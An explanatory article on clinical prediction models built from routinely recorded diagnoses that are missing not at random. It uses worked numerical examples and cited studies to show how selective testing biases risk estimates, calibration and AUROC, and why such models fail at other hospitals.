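# Clinical prediction models built on diagnoses that are missing not at random

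## What does it mean for a diagnosis to be missing not at random?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of a health condition. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has the condition now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that it will appear later. Researchers publish thousands of these models a year. According to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for such models, their main use is to support decisions such as whether to send a patient for further tests.

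Developers build a model from past patients' records, using the facts known about each patient at the time and a label stating whether the patient had the condition. Ideally an expert would read every chart and assign the label, but this costs too much for a large database, as Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. Developers instead take labels from routine care records, such as a laboratory result above some threshold, a radiologist's reading of a scan, or a diagnosis code entered for records or billing. These entries mostly exist because someone decided to investigate. If that decision depended on how likely the patient was to be ill, in ways that the data do not capture, statisticians call the diagnosis missing not at random.

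### Features, outcome, test and site

X denotes a patient's features, the recorded facts the model uses to make predictions, such as age, pulse and main complaint. Y is the outcome: 1 if the patient truly has the disease and 0 if not. Y has a value even when nobody knows it. T is 1 if the patient received the test that would reveal Y, and 0 otherwise. The recorded label is the data's entry for Y, which may be missing or wrong. A diagnostic model is meant to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of disease among all patients with given features, whether or not they were tested.

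*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) uses the same three letters in a study of breast cancer among 54,746 younger women from the UK Biobank, a large research database. X stands for seven health, demographic and genetic features, T for whether the woman had a mammogram in the ten years after those features were measured, and Y for whether she was diagnosed with breast cancer.

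A site is the hospital, department or clinic that produced the data. Its testing policy is the mixture of habits, rules and resources that decides who gets the test there, and it can change considerably in a few years. For example, doctors diagnose heart attacks by measuring troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. *Temporal Trends and Clinical Implications of Cardiac Troponin Testing in Emergency Departments* covers 727,772 emergency visits between 2017 and 2023, and reports that the share with a troponin test rose from 29.8% to 45.5%. The share rose from 13.2% to 21.7% for low-risk patients and barely changed for high-risk patients (94.2% to 95.6%). But at the Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Arizona, Hodgson, Kunze and colleagues (2022) found in *Adoption of High-sensitivity Troponin Testing and Emergency Physician Ordering Behavior* that orders fell from 28.3% of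 visits to 22% after the department adopted a more sensitive version of the test.

Sites also differ in which patients they treat. Covariate shift means that the distribution of X changes between sites while P(Y | X) stays the same. It can occur whether or not the sites' testing policies differ.

### Random, at random, not at random

The classification of missing data rests on what the chance of being tested depends on.

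- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(T | X, Y) = P(T). Testing depends on nothing about the patient.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(T | X, Y) = P(T | X). Testing may depend on the features, but among patients with the same features it does not depend on the outcome.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** P(T | X, Y) still varies with Y after X is fixed. Even among patients with the same recorded features, the ill are more likely (or less likely) to get the test.

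The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, since whether a patient is tested can still depend strongly on the patient's features, X. Equivalently, MAR means that tested and untested patients with the same X have the same risk of disease.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department with chest pain, and age is the only recorded feature. Of the 500 patients over 60, 100 (20%) are having a heart attack. Of the 500 younger patients, 20 (4%) are. Anyone who gets a troponin test is diagnosed correctly.

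Suppose first that a faulty machine ruins half of all blood samples, regardless of which patients they came from. The results are then missing completely at random (MCAR), and those that survive still show the true rates of heart attack, 20% in the older patients and 4% in the younger.

Now suppose the machine works, but the department draws lots within each age group to test four in five older patients and one in five younger ones. The missing diagnoses are then MAR. Of all tested patients, 16.8% are having a heart attack, compared with 12% of all patients who came in, because the older group is overrepresented. But within each age group, the rates are still 20% for older patients and 4% for younger ones, and a model that includes age will estimate these rates correctly.

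Finally, suppose doctors test the same number of patients in each age group as before, but choose them by how ill they look. They test a 45-year-old who is grey and sweating, and send home one who is comfortable. Say they catch 95 of the 100 heart attacks in older patients and 16 of the 20 in younger ones. Among the 100 younger patients with a result, 16% are having a heart attack, four times the true rate for their age. Among the 400 without a result, the rate is 1%, so the diagnosis is MNAR.

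A researcher with only the hospital's data sees 16 heart attacks in 100 tested younger patients. Younger patients at this hospital may really have a 16% risk, or the doctors may have chosen to test those at higher risk. The data fit both explanations. Balachandar and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, all or none of the untested patients could have the disease. The true risk for these younger patients could therefore be anywhere between 3.2% and 83.2%.

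Laboratory results can be missing in the same three ways. In *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an accidentally damaged sample as an example of MCAR, and a test ordered on the basis of age, sex and the last visit as an example of MAR. Their example of MNAR is haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that doctors order when they suspect diabetes. Of the participants they analysed in the US research programme All of Us, 96.3% had a white blood cell count, which is a routine test, while 26.2% had a result for C-reactive protein, which doctors usually order only when they suspect inflammation.

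### What doctors see and the record lacks

Experienced clinicians notice a lot within seconds of meeting an emergency patient. *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* lists the colour of the face, the position of the body, the pattern of breathing, changes in the voice, and the smell of urine or alcohol. Little of this is recorded in the fields that developers use for X.

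Visser, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Features of Clinical Judgment to Improve Assessment of Disease Severity*, tried to measure such impressions. Staff at the University Medical Center Groningen rated how ill each of 517 emergency patients was on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 1.67 times the odds of admission to intensive care and 1.33 times the odds of death within 28 days. Age, triage urgency, vital signs and things the staff reported noticing, such as dry mucous membranes or the look in the patient's eyes, together explained about 40% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest is presumably noise or differences between raters. The odds ratios are also not adjusted for vital signs, so they do not show how much the impression adds to a good record. Still, it would be surprising if it added nothing, and even a small addition is enough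 to violate MAR.

Balachandar and colleagues build this into their model as an unrecorded variable, such as how much pain the patient is in, that affects both T and Y. The variable has to affect both. If a night shift is short of laboratory staff and orders fewer tests for everyone, the record may not show why, but the missing results are unrelated to who was ill. Because the variable must also be unrecorded, whether a diagnosis is MNAR depends on both the testing policy and what is in the record. If every file contained a score like the Groningen one, the same decisions by the same doctors might produce data that are close to MAR.

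### Two ways to treat the untested

Developers with thousands of untested patients usually either leave them out of training or evaluation (a tested-only analysis, restricted to patients with T = 1) or record them all as free of the disease (untested-as-negative labelling).

The advantage of tested-only analysis is that every label rests on a real result. It is also sound for regression under MCAR or MAR, as Chen and colleagues note. However, it discards nine-tenths of the data if nine-tenths of the patients lack the test. Even under MAR, the training data can include too few patients of some kinds. Chang and Wiens (2024) observe in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that doctors often use a threshold to decide whom to test, so some kinds of patient almost never get the test. The model then has to extrapolate to those patients.

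Developers who label untested patients as negative want a model that applies to all patients. According to Chang and colleagues, researchers typically argue that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to that small fraction. Sometimes the label follows from the definition of the disease. Many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from criteria that include laboratory results, so a patient without those results counts as negative by definition. Models of hospital-acquired infections often use such criteria too.

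The chest pain example shows what each treatment does to the estimated risk of a heart attack.

| How the department tests | Treatment of the untested | Over 60 | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | | 20% | 4% |
| Faulty machine (MCAR) | Tested-only | 20% | 4% |
| | Untested-as-negative | 10% | 2% |
| Lots drawn by age (MAR) | Tested-only | 20% | 4% |
| | Untested-as-negative | 16% | 0.8% |
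| Doctors' impression (MNAR) | Tested-only | 24% | 16% |
| | Untested-as-negative | 19% | 3.2% |

In the untested-as-negative rows, a patient gets a positive label only by being ill and getting the test, so the model learns P(Y = 1 | X) × P(T = 1 | X, Y = 1), the true risk multiplied by the chance that an ill patient gets tested. For younger patients under the lottery, that is 4% × 20%, or 0.8%. Treating untested patients as negative therefore underestimates risk even under MCAR, though the error shrinks as doctors get better at picking out the ill. Analysing only tested patients gives the right risk under the lottery but a badly wrong one when doctors are skilled at choosing whom to test.

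So neither way of handling untested patients is safer in general. The doctors in the example are also good at spotting heart attacks in both age groups. If doctors missed them more often in one group, counting untested patients as negative would make that group look healthier than it is. Both methods can also distort how strongly a feature such as age appears to predict the disease.

### AUROC and calibration

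Researchers rely on two measures to evaluate prediction models. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk will turn out to have the disease.

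A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still estimate their risks badly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But the predicted risks would then be too low to recommend advanced surgery, even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer.

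Both measures compare predictions with Y. Where Y is missing, an evaluator has only the recorded labels, so any errors in them also affect the evaluation.

### Three names for the problem

Statisticians, researchers on diagnostic tests and computer scientists each came to this problem separately and named it for themselves.

The standard reference on missing data in statistics is a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Before then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), the popular practice was to assume that values went missing totally at random. Rubin showed that MAR is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the process that made the data incomplete and still draw correct inferences. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin's paper does not mention MCAR, and that several later authors cite him for a definition of MAR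 slightly different from his, which concerned only the pattern of gaps that occurred. The equations above follow the later style and are statements about variables.

In research on diagnostic tests, verification bias is the error that arises when only some patients get the reference test, which shows definitively who is ill. Prostate cancer is the textbook case, used in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Men get a biopsy only if their level of PSA, a blood marker, exceeds some threshold, so doctors know little about cancer in men below it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists referral bias, ascertainment bias and work-up bias as other names for the error. It also states that leaving out the unverified patients overstates sensitivity (the share of ill people the test detects) and understates specificity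 (the share of healthy people it clears).

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analyse data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 went on to coronary angiography, the reference test for narrowed arteries. Among those 471, the scan was positive in 195 of the 200 patients with disease and negative in 39 of the 271 without it, a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. But 427 of the 471 had a positive scan, so these figures are a poor guide to the scan's accuracy in all 2,688. If the scan result and other recorded facts fully explain who went on to angiography, the missing diagnoses are MAR. If doctors also relied on their own judgement of who was ill, they are MNAR. One review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias that the researchers had not recognised in 26%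 of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

The newest name for this problem is selective labels, a machine learning term usually traced to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The problem also arises well outside medicine. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. D'Amour (2025) says in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the core problem is evaluation data collected under the same decision system that developers hope to improve.

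Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, treat selective labels as a special case of missing data, and equate MAR with what economists call selection on observables. Calling a problem selective labels does not settle whether MAR holds. Chang and Wiens assume that testing depends only on recorded data, while Balachandar and colleagues assume that it does not. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer under MAR, provided every kind of person has some chance of a label, but only a range when the decision maker sees information that the data do not contain. Notation also varies between papers, and in Arifin and Yusof's tutorial T stands for the result of the test under study.

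### Missing outcomes and missing predictors

A troponin blood test reveals the outcome in a model for heart attack, but it could be a predictor in a model of death after admission. Doctors order the test for a reason in either case, and *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that the absence of a measurement can itself carry information about the patient.

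When a predictor is missing, developers can use that information. A simple way is to add a yes-or-no column for each feature, showing whether it was measured, so that the model can learn what a missing value predicts. Values will also be missing when doctors use the model, so it needs a way to fill them in or work without them. The developers of QRISK3, a model of cardiovascular risk, filled them in with an elaborate statistical procedure, but in use the model substitutes averages by age and sex. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) examines how restricting a study to patients with complete features can make the model fit other patients badly. Despite these difficulties, the developers in all this work know who fell ill, so they can check their predictions.

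That check is not possible when the outcome is missing. The column that records whether the value is missing is then T, which has no value yet when a doctor consults the model about whether to order the test, and patients with T = 0 have no result to compare with the prediction.

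## How does selective testing create correlations that the disease does not have?

A model trained on routine records can link a feature to a disease even if the feature affects only who gets tested. The same records can make the feature look harmful or protective, depending on how developers handle untested patients. If the test is always right, short algebra gives the size of the error in each case.

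### The formula for untested-as-negative labelling

Only ill patients who get the test have a positive label, so, as in the chest pain example, the model learns the true risk multiplied by the chance that an ill patient gets tested:

P(label = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(T = 1 | X, Y = 1)

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for any data in which some positive cases are labeled and all other cases are unlabeled. The derivation assumes only that no negative case gets a positive label. Researchers in this field call the testing factor on the right-hand side the propensity score, as does the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018).

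Under MAR, the testing factor is P(T = 1 | X), the testing rate for patients with those features, and it still affects apparent risk. If doctors test one group twice as often as another with the same risk, the first group will appear to have twice the risk.

The labels alone are not enough to separate the risk of disease from the chance that an ill patient is tested. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that a low chance of being positive and a low chance of getting a label can both explain an unlabelled case. If 6% of a group have a positive label, the true risk may be 6% if every ill patient was tested, or 10% if only 60% of them were.

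### The formula for tested-only analysis

For tested patients, odds are easier to work with. The odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it, so a 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9.

Among patients with features X, the share who are ill and get the test is P(Y = 1 | X) × P(T = 1 | X, Y = 1). The share who are healthy and get the test is P(Y = 0 | X) × P(T = 1 | X, Y = 0). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of disease among tested patients:

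odds among the tested = true odds × P(T = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(T = 1 | X, Y = 0)

The multiplier at the end is the testing rate among ill patients divided by the rate among healthy patients with the same features. Under MAR it equals 1, and the risk among tested patients equals the true risk. Under MNAR it differs from 1 for at least some patients. For example, if doctors test the ill six times as often as the healthy, true odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9 among tested patients, and a 10% risk appears to be 40%.

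*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (Kundu, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how selection affects logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weight for each feature to get the logarithm of the odds. Selection multiplies the odds, which adds the logarithm of the multiplier to that sum. If the multiplier varies with a feature, the regression gives that feature the wrong weight. Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

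### One hospital, two opposite conclusions

An invented hospital, hospital A, has 2,000 patients, half of whom have a feature F. F might be living in a nursing home, with the hospital routinely testing nursing home residents on arrival. Of the 1,000 patients with F, 100 are ill, as are 100 of the 1,000 without it, so F is unrelated to the disease.

The hospital tests 90% of patients with F, whether or not they look ill. Patients without F get the test only if a doctor orders it. Because ill patients tend to look worse, doctors test 60% of the ill patients without F and 10% of the healthy ones.

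| | With F | Without F |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and tested | 90 | 60 |
| Healthy and tested | 810 | 90 |
| **True risk** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Risk in tested-only data | 90 of 900 = 10% | 60 of 150 = 40% |
| Risk in untested-as-negative data | 90 of 1,000 = 9% | 60 of 1,000 = 6% |

F makes no difference to the true risk. But in the same hospital's records, patients with F will appear to have a quarter of the risk of those without it if a developer keeps only tested patients, and one and a half times the risk if the developer counts untested patients as negative.

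The formulas give the same figures. For patients with F, the tested-only multiplier is 90% / 90%, or 1, so their estimated risk is correct. For those without F, it is 60% / 10%, or 6. Labelling untested patients as negative instead multiplies the true 10% risk by 0.9 in patients with F and by 0.6 in those without.

Suppose the doctors could not tell who was ill, and chose 150 of the patients without F at random. About 15 of them would test positive, so using only tested patients would give the correct risk of 10%. But counting the untested as negative would give a risk of 1.5% without F and 9% with it, so F would seem to multiply the risk by six.

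### Why tested patients show a false association

The tested-only error is an example of collider bias. In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Hospital A's diagram has an arrow from F to T because of the rule about nursing homes. It also has an arrow from the disease Y to how ill the patient looks, and another from there to T. Neither F nor Y affects the other, and they have no common cause. T is called a collider because the paths from F and Y meet there.

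F is unrelated to illness among all 2,000 patients, but among tested patients, those without F are more likely to be ill. The rule alone can explain why a patient with F was tested. A patient without F must have been tested for some other reason, most likely because they looked ill.

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly correlated among the pupils. The paper also notes that a feature and a disease can become correlated in this way even if neither affects selection itself, as long as something that influences the feature and something that influences the disease both affect who gets into the data.

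The false association can go in either direction. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) shows that the odds ratio (the odds of disease with a feature divided by the odds without it) among selected people equals the true odds ratio multiplied by an interaction term. For hospital A, this term is the factor by which F multiplies the chance of a test in ill patients, divided by the same factor in healthy patients. F multiplies the chance by 1.5 in ill patients (from 60% to 90%) and by 9 in healthy patients (from 10% to 90%). Dividing 1.5 by 9 gives one-sixth, so the odds ratio among tested patients is one-sixth when it should be 1.

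Jiang and Ding also prove a rule that needs less information. If a feature and a disease each make selection more likely, and together they raise its probability by no more than the sum of their separate effects, then the odds ratio among those selected is never higher than the true one. They apply this to a study of sudden infant death in which the odds ratio for antibiotic use in pregnancy was 1.42. If the conditions hold, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42.

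However, the conditions do not always hold. The statistician Joseph Berkson constructed examples in which two unrelated diseases appear positively associated among hospital patients. The bias can also outweigh a real effect. In a calculation in *Why most studies into COVID19 risk factors may be producing flawed conclusions* (Fenton, 2020), smoking raises the true risk of infection from 10% to 11% but looks protective among the tested.

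Counting untested patients as negative excludes nobody, so it leads to error in a different way. In the causal diagram that Chang and colleagues use, arrows run from both the disease and the test (T) to the recorded label. At hospital A, this creates a path from F to T to the label. F therefore has a causal effect on the label, but only by affecting who gets tested.

### Features recorded more fully after a positive result

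Features can also be wrong or incomplete in ways that depend on the outcome. After a positive test, a doctor may go back and ask the patient about family history, travel or earlier symptoms, and record the answers. The doctor has less reason to ask after a negative test.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital tests all 1,000 of its patients and finds that 100 are ill. One in five patients has a family history of the disease, among both the ill and the healthy. Positive results prompt staff to ask more questions, so they record the family history of 90% of the ill patients who have one, but only 50% of the healthy ones. The records then contain a family history for 18 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. Of these 108 patients, 16.7% are ill, compared with 9.2% of the other 892. No outcome is missing or wrong, yet family history appears to predict a disease it has no connection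 with. The pattern would disappear when doctors used the model on new patients, because those patients would not have test results yet.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by using only what staff recorded before the test result. But a doctor who already suspects a disease may take a fuller history before ordering the test. Some studies of a British general practice database also use only coded entries and omit free text, as Price, Stapley and colleagues (2016) note in *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss*. If doctors are more likely to code a symptom when they suspect cancer, the symptom will look more closely tied to cancer than it is.

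Sicker patients generally have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1). *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* describes a related effect called informed presence bias, in which people who see doctors more often are more likely to receive diagnoses of all kinds.

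Selective testing can make two diseases look more closely related than they are. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* compared young adults' medical records with health surveys and found a significantly stronger association between asthma and diabetes in the records. Patients with recorded diabetes also used more health care, which gave doctors more chances to record either condition. Methods meant to correct for this weakened the association, and one produced an estimate close to that from the surveys. These results fit the explanation, but other differences between the records and the surveys may also have contributed.

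### What test orders reveal

Doctors seldom write down how worried they are, but the tests they order give some indication. Ordering is informative when knowing that a doctor ordered a test helps predict what will happen to the patient, whatever the test shows.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined whether having a laboratory test, whatever its result, was associated with being alive three years after the study year ended. They studied 272 kinds of test, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found an association for 233 of the tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which included cholesterol measurements and other tests that doctors typically order at check-ups, were associated with a lower risk of death.

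The researchers then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these tests (68%).

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Survival was 85.4% in the first group, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Agniel and colleagues attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early morning tests are also more common among patients staying in hospital, but this accounted for only part of the pattern. Survival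 also varied with the time since the previous test. It was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and 97.4% for those with a low count at least a year after theirs.

These models were deliberately simple. Adding diagnoses, drugs and smoking would presumably account for some of the information in the test orders, so the study does not prove that testing depends on the outcome once a rich set of features is known. Some laboratory values also follow a natural daily rhythm. Still, Agniel and colleagues argue that an order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which is not coded anywhere else. Such information makes the tested-only multiplier differ from 1.

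Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from doctors' actions, without any measurements of the patient's body. They trained it on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using demographic and admission details and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day. The list showed, for example, that a patient was given a troponin test, but not the result. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. The published model came from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough.

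Developers could therefore add orders for other tests to the model's features. This would capture some of the doctors' suspicion and could bring the data closer to MAR, but it would also tie the model to local ordering habits. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and gets a normal result. The doctor may then rule the condition out, while the model still rates the patient as high risk because of the order.

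Researchers can also mistake the effects of test-ordering habits for biology. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the body clock seemed to cause 24-hour variation in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Later work found that at least part of the variation arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

### When selective testing does no harm

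Even under MNAR, tested-only analysis can estimate a feature's effect correctly while getting the risks wrong. If hospital A tested 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy both with and without F, 40% of tested patients in each group would be positive. The estimated risks would be four times too high, but the analysis would correctly show that F makes no difference. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a case-control study, in which researchers deliberately recruit a larger share of the ill than of the healthy.

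Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, give a broader condition. A feature's odds ratio is estimated correctly if the feature multiplies the chance of a test by the same amount in ill and healthy patients. For example, F could double the chance of a test in both groups without distorting its odds ratio. This holds in large samples if the regression model has the right form.

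The condition is hard to meet because many diagnoses are cut-offs on a continuous scale, and doctors respond to how severe the illness is. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* (Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) shows that odds ratios for such diagnoses are biased even if the feature and severity affect selection independently, though the bias is small unless severity has a strong effect. The bias was larger in simulations where the feature changed how strongly severity affected selection. In these, the log odds ratio was off by 7% when a fifth of the outcomes were missing and by 34% when four-fifths were.

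Labelling untested patients as negative causes no error if every ill patient gets the test, however few healthy patients do. If doctors test the same share of ill patients in every group, the estimated risks are all too low by the same proportion, but comparisons between groups are still correct. Chang and colleagues point to a weaker condition under which a model still ranks patients correctly: an ill patient's chance of going untested must only fall as the patient's risk rises. Hospital A breaks this condition because its two groups have the same risk, but ill patients in one are much more likely to get the test.

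Chang and colleagues call their conditions restrictive. In their simulations, testing too few people in a low-risk group hardly affected the model, and its AUROC differed between the groups by at most 0.01. Testing too few people in a high-risk group made the difference larger. In real admissions to a Boston hospital, they found that Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to receive several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. This makes it risky to assume that doctors test the same share of the ill in every group, although it does not show that more ill Black patients went untested.

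Finally, a false association can be useful if doctors apply the model only to patients selected in the same way as those in the training data. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why a predictor and an outcome may be associated: one may cause the other, they may share a cause, or the data may include only people selected through an effect of both. A model used only for prediction can use any of these associations. Griffith and colleagues note that the last kind, collider bias, can even improve predictions while the pattern of selection stays the same. At hospital A, the correct risk for a patient without F is 40% if the doctors have already decided to test the patient, but 10% if the patient has just arrived.

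## Why does such a model look accurate where it was built and fail elsewhere?

Developers usually check a model by setting some patients aside before training and then comparing the model's predictions with those patients' labels. This held-out test set shows whether the model has merely memorised chance patterns. But the same doctors, with the same habits, decided which patients in both sets to test for the disease. If those habits created a false association in the training data, the test set contains it too, and a model that uses it will score better than one that does not.

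### One model at three hospitals

At hypothetical hospital A, the true risk is 10% with or without feature F, but a model trained on tested patients predicts 10% with F and 40% without it. These predictions match the observed rates in a large test set from the same hospital, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

The model's AUROC will be 0.65. Among tested patients, 40% of the ill lack F (60 of 150), compared with 10% of the healthy (90 of 900). In a random pair of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill one has the higher score 36% of the time (40% × 90%). The scores tie 58% of the time, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.29. This is modest, but F has no connection with the disease, and a real model could combine many such features.

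Suppose two other hospitals try the model on patients with the same true risks. Hospital B tests everyone. Hospital C reverses Hospital A's testing pattern. On arrival, it tests 90% of patients without F. Its doctors choose which patients with F to test, and they test 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy.

| Hospital | Observed risk with F (predicted 10%) | Observed risk without F (predicted 40%) | AUROC |
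|---|---|---|---|
| A, where developers built the model | 10% | 40% | 0.65 |
| B, which tests everyone | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| C, with the opposite habits | 40% | 10% | 0.35 |

At B, the model is no better than guessing and predicts four times the true risk for half the patients. At C, it usually ranks patients the wrong way round.

The model is just as wrong about the patients who arrive at hospital A as it is about those at B. If A tested all 2,000 of its patients, the results would match B's. The model looks accurate at A only because the evaluation leaves out the 950 patients A didn't test.

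Counting untested patients as negative produces a milder version of the same pattern. The resulting model predicts 9% for patients with F and 6% for those without it, which matches the labels at A. Its AUROC is 0.55 at A, 0.50 at B and 0.45 at C.

### Why a second hospital may confirm the error

External validation means checking a model on new patients from another place or a later period. This would show that hospital A's model fails at B or C. But at a hospital D with the same habits as A, the model would again have an AUROC of 0.65 and perfect calibration, so the researchers would report a successful external validation even though the association behind the predictions does not exist.

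Checking the model at more hospitals helps only if some of them choose patients for testing differently, and hospitals that follow the same national guideline may not. Checking it on data from a later year at the same hospital is an even weaker test, unless the hospital changed its testing policy in between.

Methodologists warn against relying on one external validation, for reasons that are not specific to missing diagnoses. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends assessing performance across many locations and over time, because one good result does not prove that a model works everywhere. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, which concerns recovery from a type of brain haemorrhage, concludes that performance can depend heavily on which validation data researchers choose.

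*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied patients from six hospitals in the US, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The less two hospitals' patients resembled each other, the worse a model from one was calibrated at the other. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had only surgery and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Some correlation was almost bound to appear because the measure of resemblance included the outcome itself. Still, the results support the view that good calibration at a second hospital may only show that its patients are similar to those at the first.

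### Sixty years of models that did not travel

Clinical models have failed at new sites for as long as they have existed. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner implemented the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall later found similar failures with data from three sites and blamed differences in the conditional probabilities the model relied on. In the 1970s Alvan Feinstein argued that the idea of probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed, because even the definitions of clinical observations varied between sites. In 1981 Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic system from one site's data that would work at others. Large surveys had shown that diseases differed greatly between places in how common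 they were and how they appeared.

Lasko and colleagues divide the causes into those that developers control and those inherent in how clinical data arise. Developers can overfit the model to chance patterns, include information from after the time of prediction in the features, or define a variable differently at the new site. They can also apply the model to the wrong question. For example, pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often than other pneumonia patients under usual hospital care, because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern predicted survival correctly for patients in hospital, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide whom to send home. The tested-only model at hospital A would have a similar fault if doctors used it to decide whom to test.

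The inherent causes of this failure are differences in how common the causes of disease are and in how each site observes and records its patients, including which tests it orders and when. A powerful model can learn what it means that a particular doctor ordered a test, or that the test took place on a weekend. Lasko and colleagues do not consider this cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a scan and why. They know of no experiment that measures how much each cause contributes, but they expect the inherent ones to explain many failures.

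Lasko and colleagues give an example of how a model can fail at a new site without any change in the disease. A model that used retinal scans to decide on referrals had an error rate of 5.5% on its original test set and 46% on images from a different type of scanner. The first part of the model turned the raw image into a map of tissue layers, and the second part interpreted the map. After the researchers retrained only the first part for the new scanner, the error rate fell to 3%. Lasko and colleagues point out that this worked because the researchers knew what the tissue layers were and could label them. A hospital that wants to correct for its testing policy has no such labels for untested patients.

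### Which differences between hospitals look alike

Suppose a hospital differs from A in one respect, and its staff check A's model on their own tested patients.

| Difference from hospital A | Observed risk with F | Observed risk without F | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Covariate shift: only 200 of 2,000 patients have F | 10% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Changed prevalence: the disease is twice as common in both groups | 20% | 60% | 0.65 |
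| Changed testing policy: doctors test healthy patients 4/9 as often | 20% | 60% | 0.65 |

Covariate shift changes the AUROC here but not the calibration, so a different AUROC at a new site does not by itself mean the predicted risks are wrong. Doubling the prevalence multiplies the odds of disease by 2.25 in both groups. Developers can correct for this in a simple model by adding a constant.

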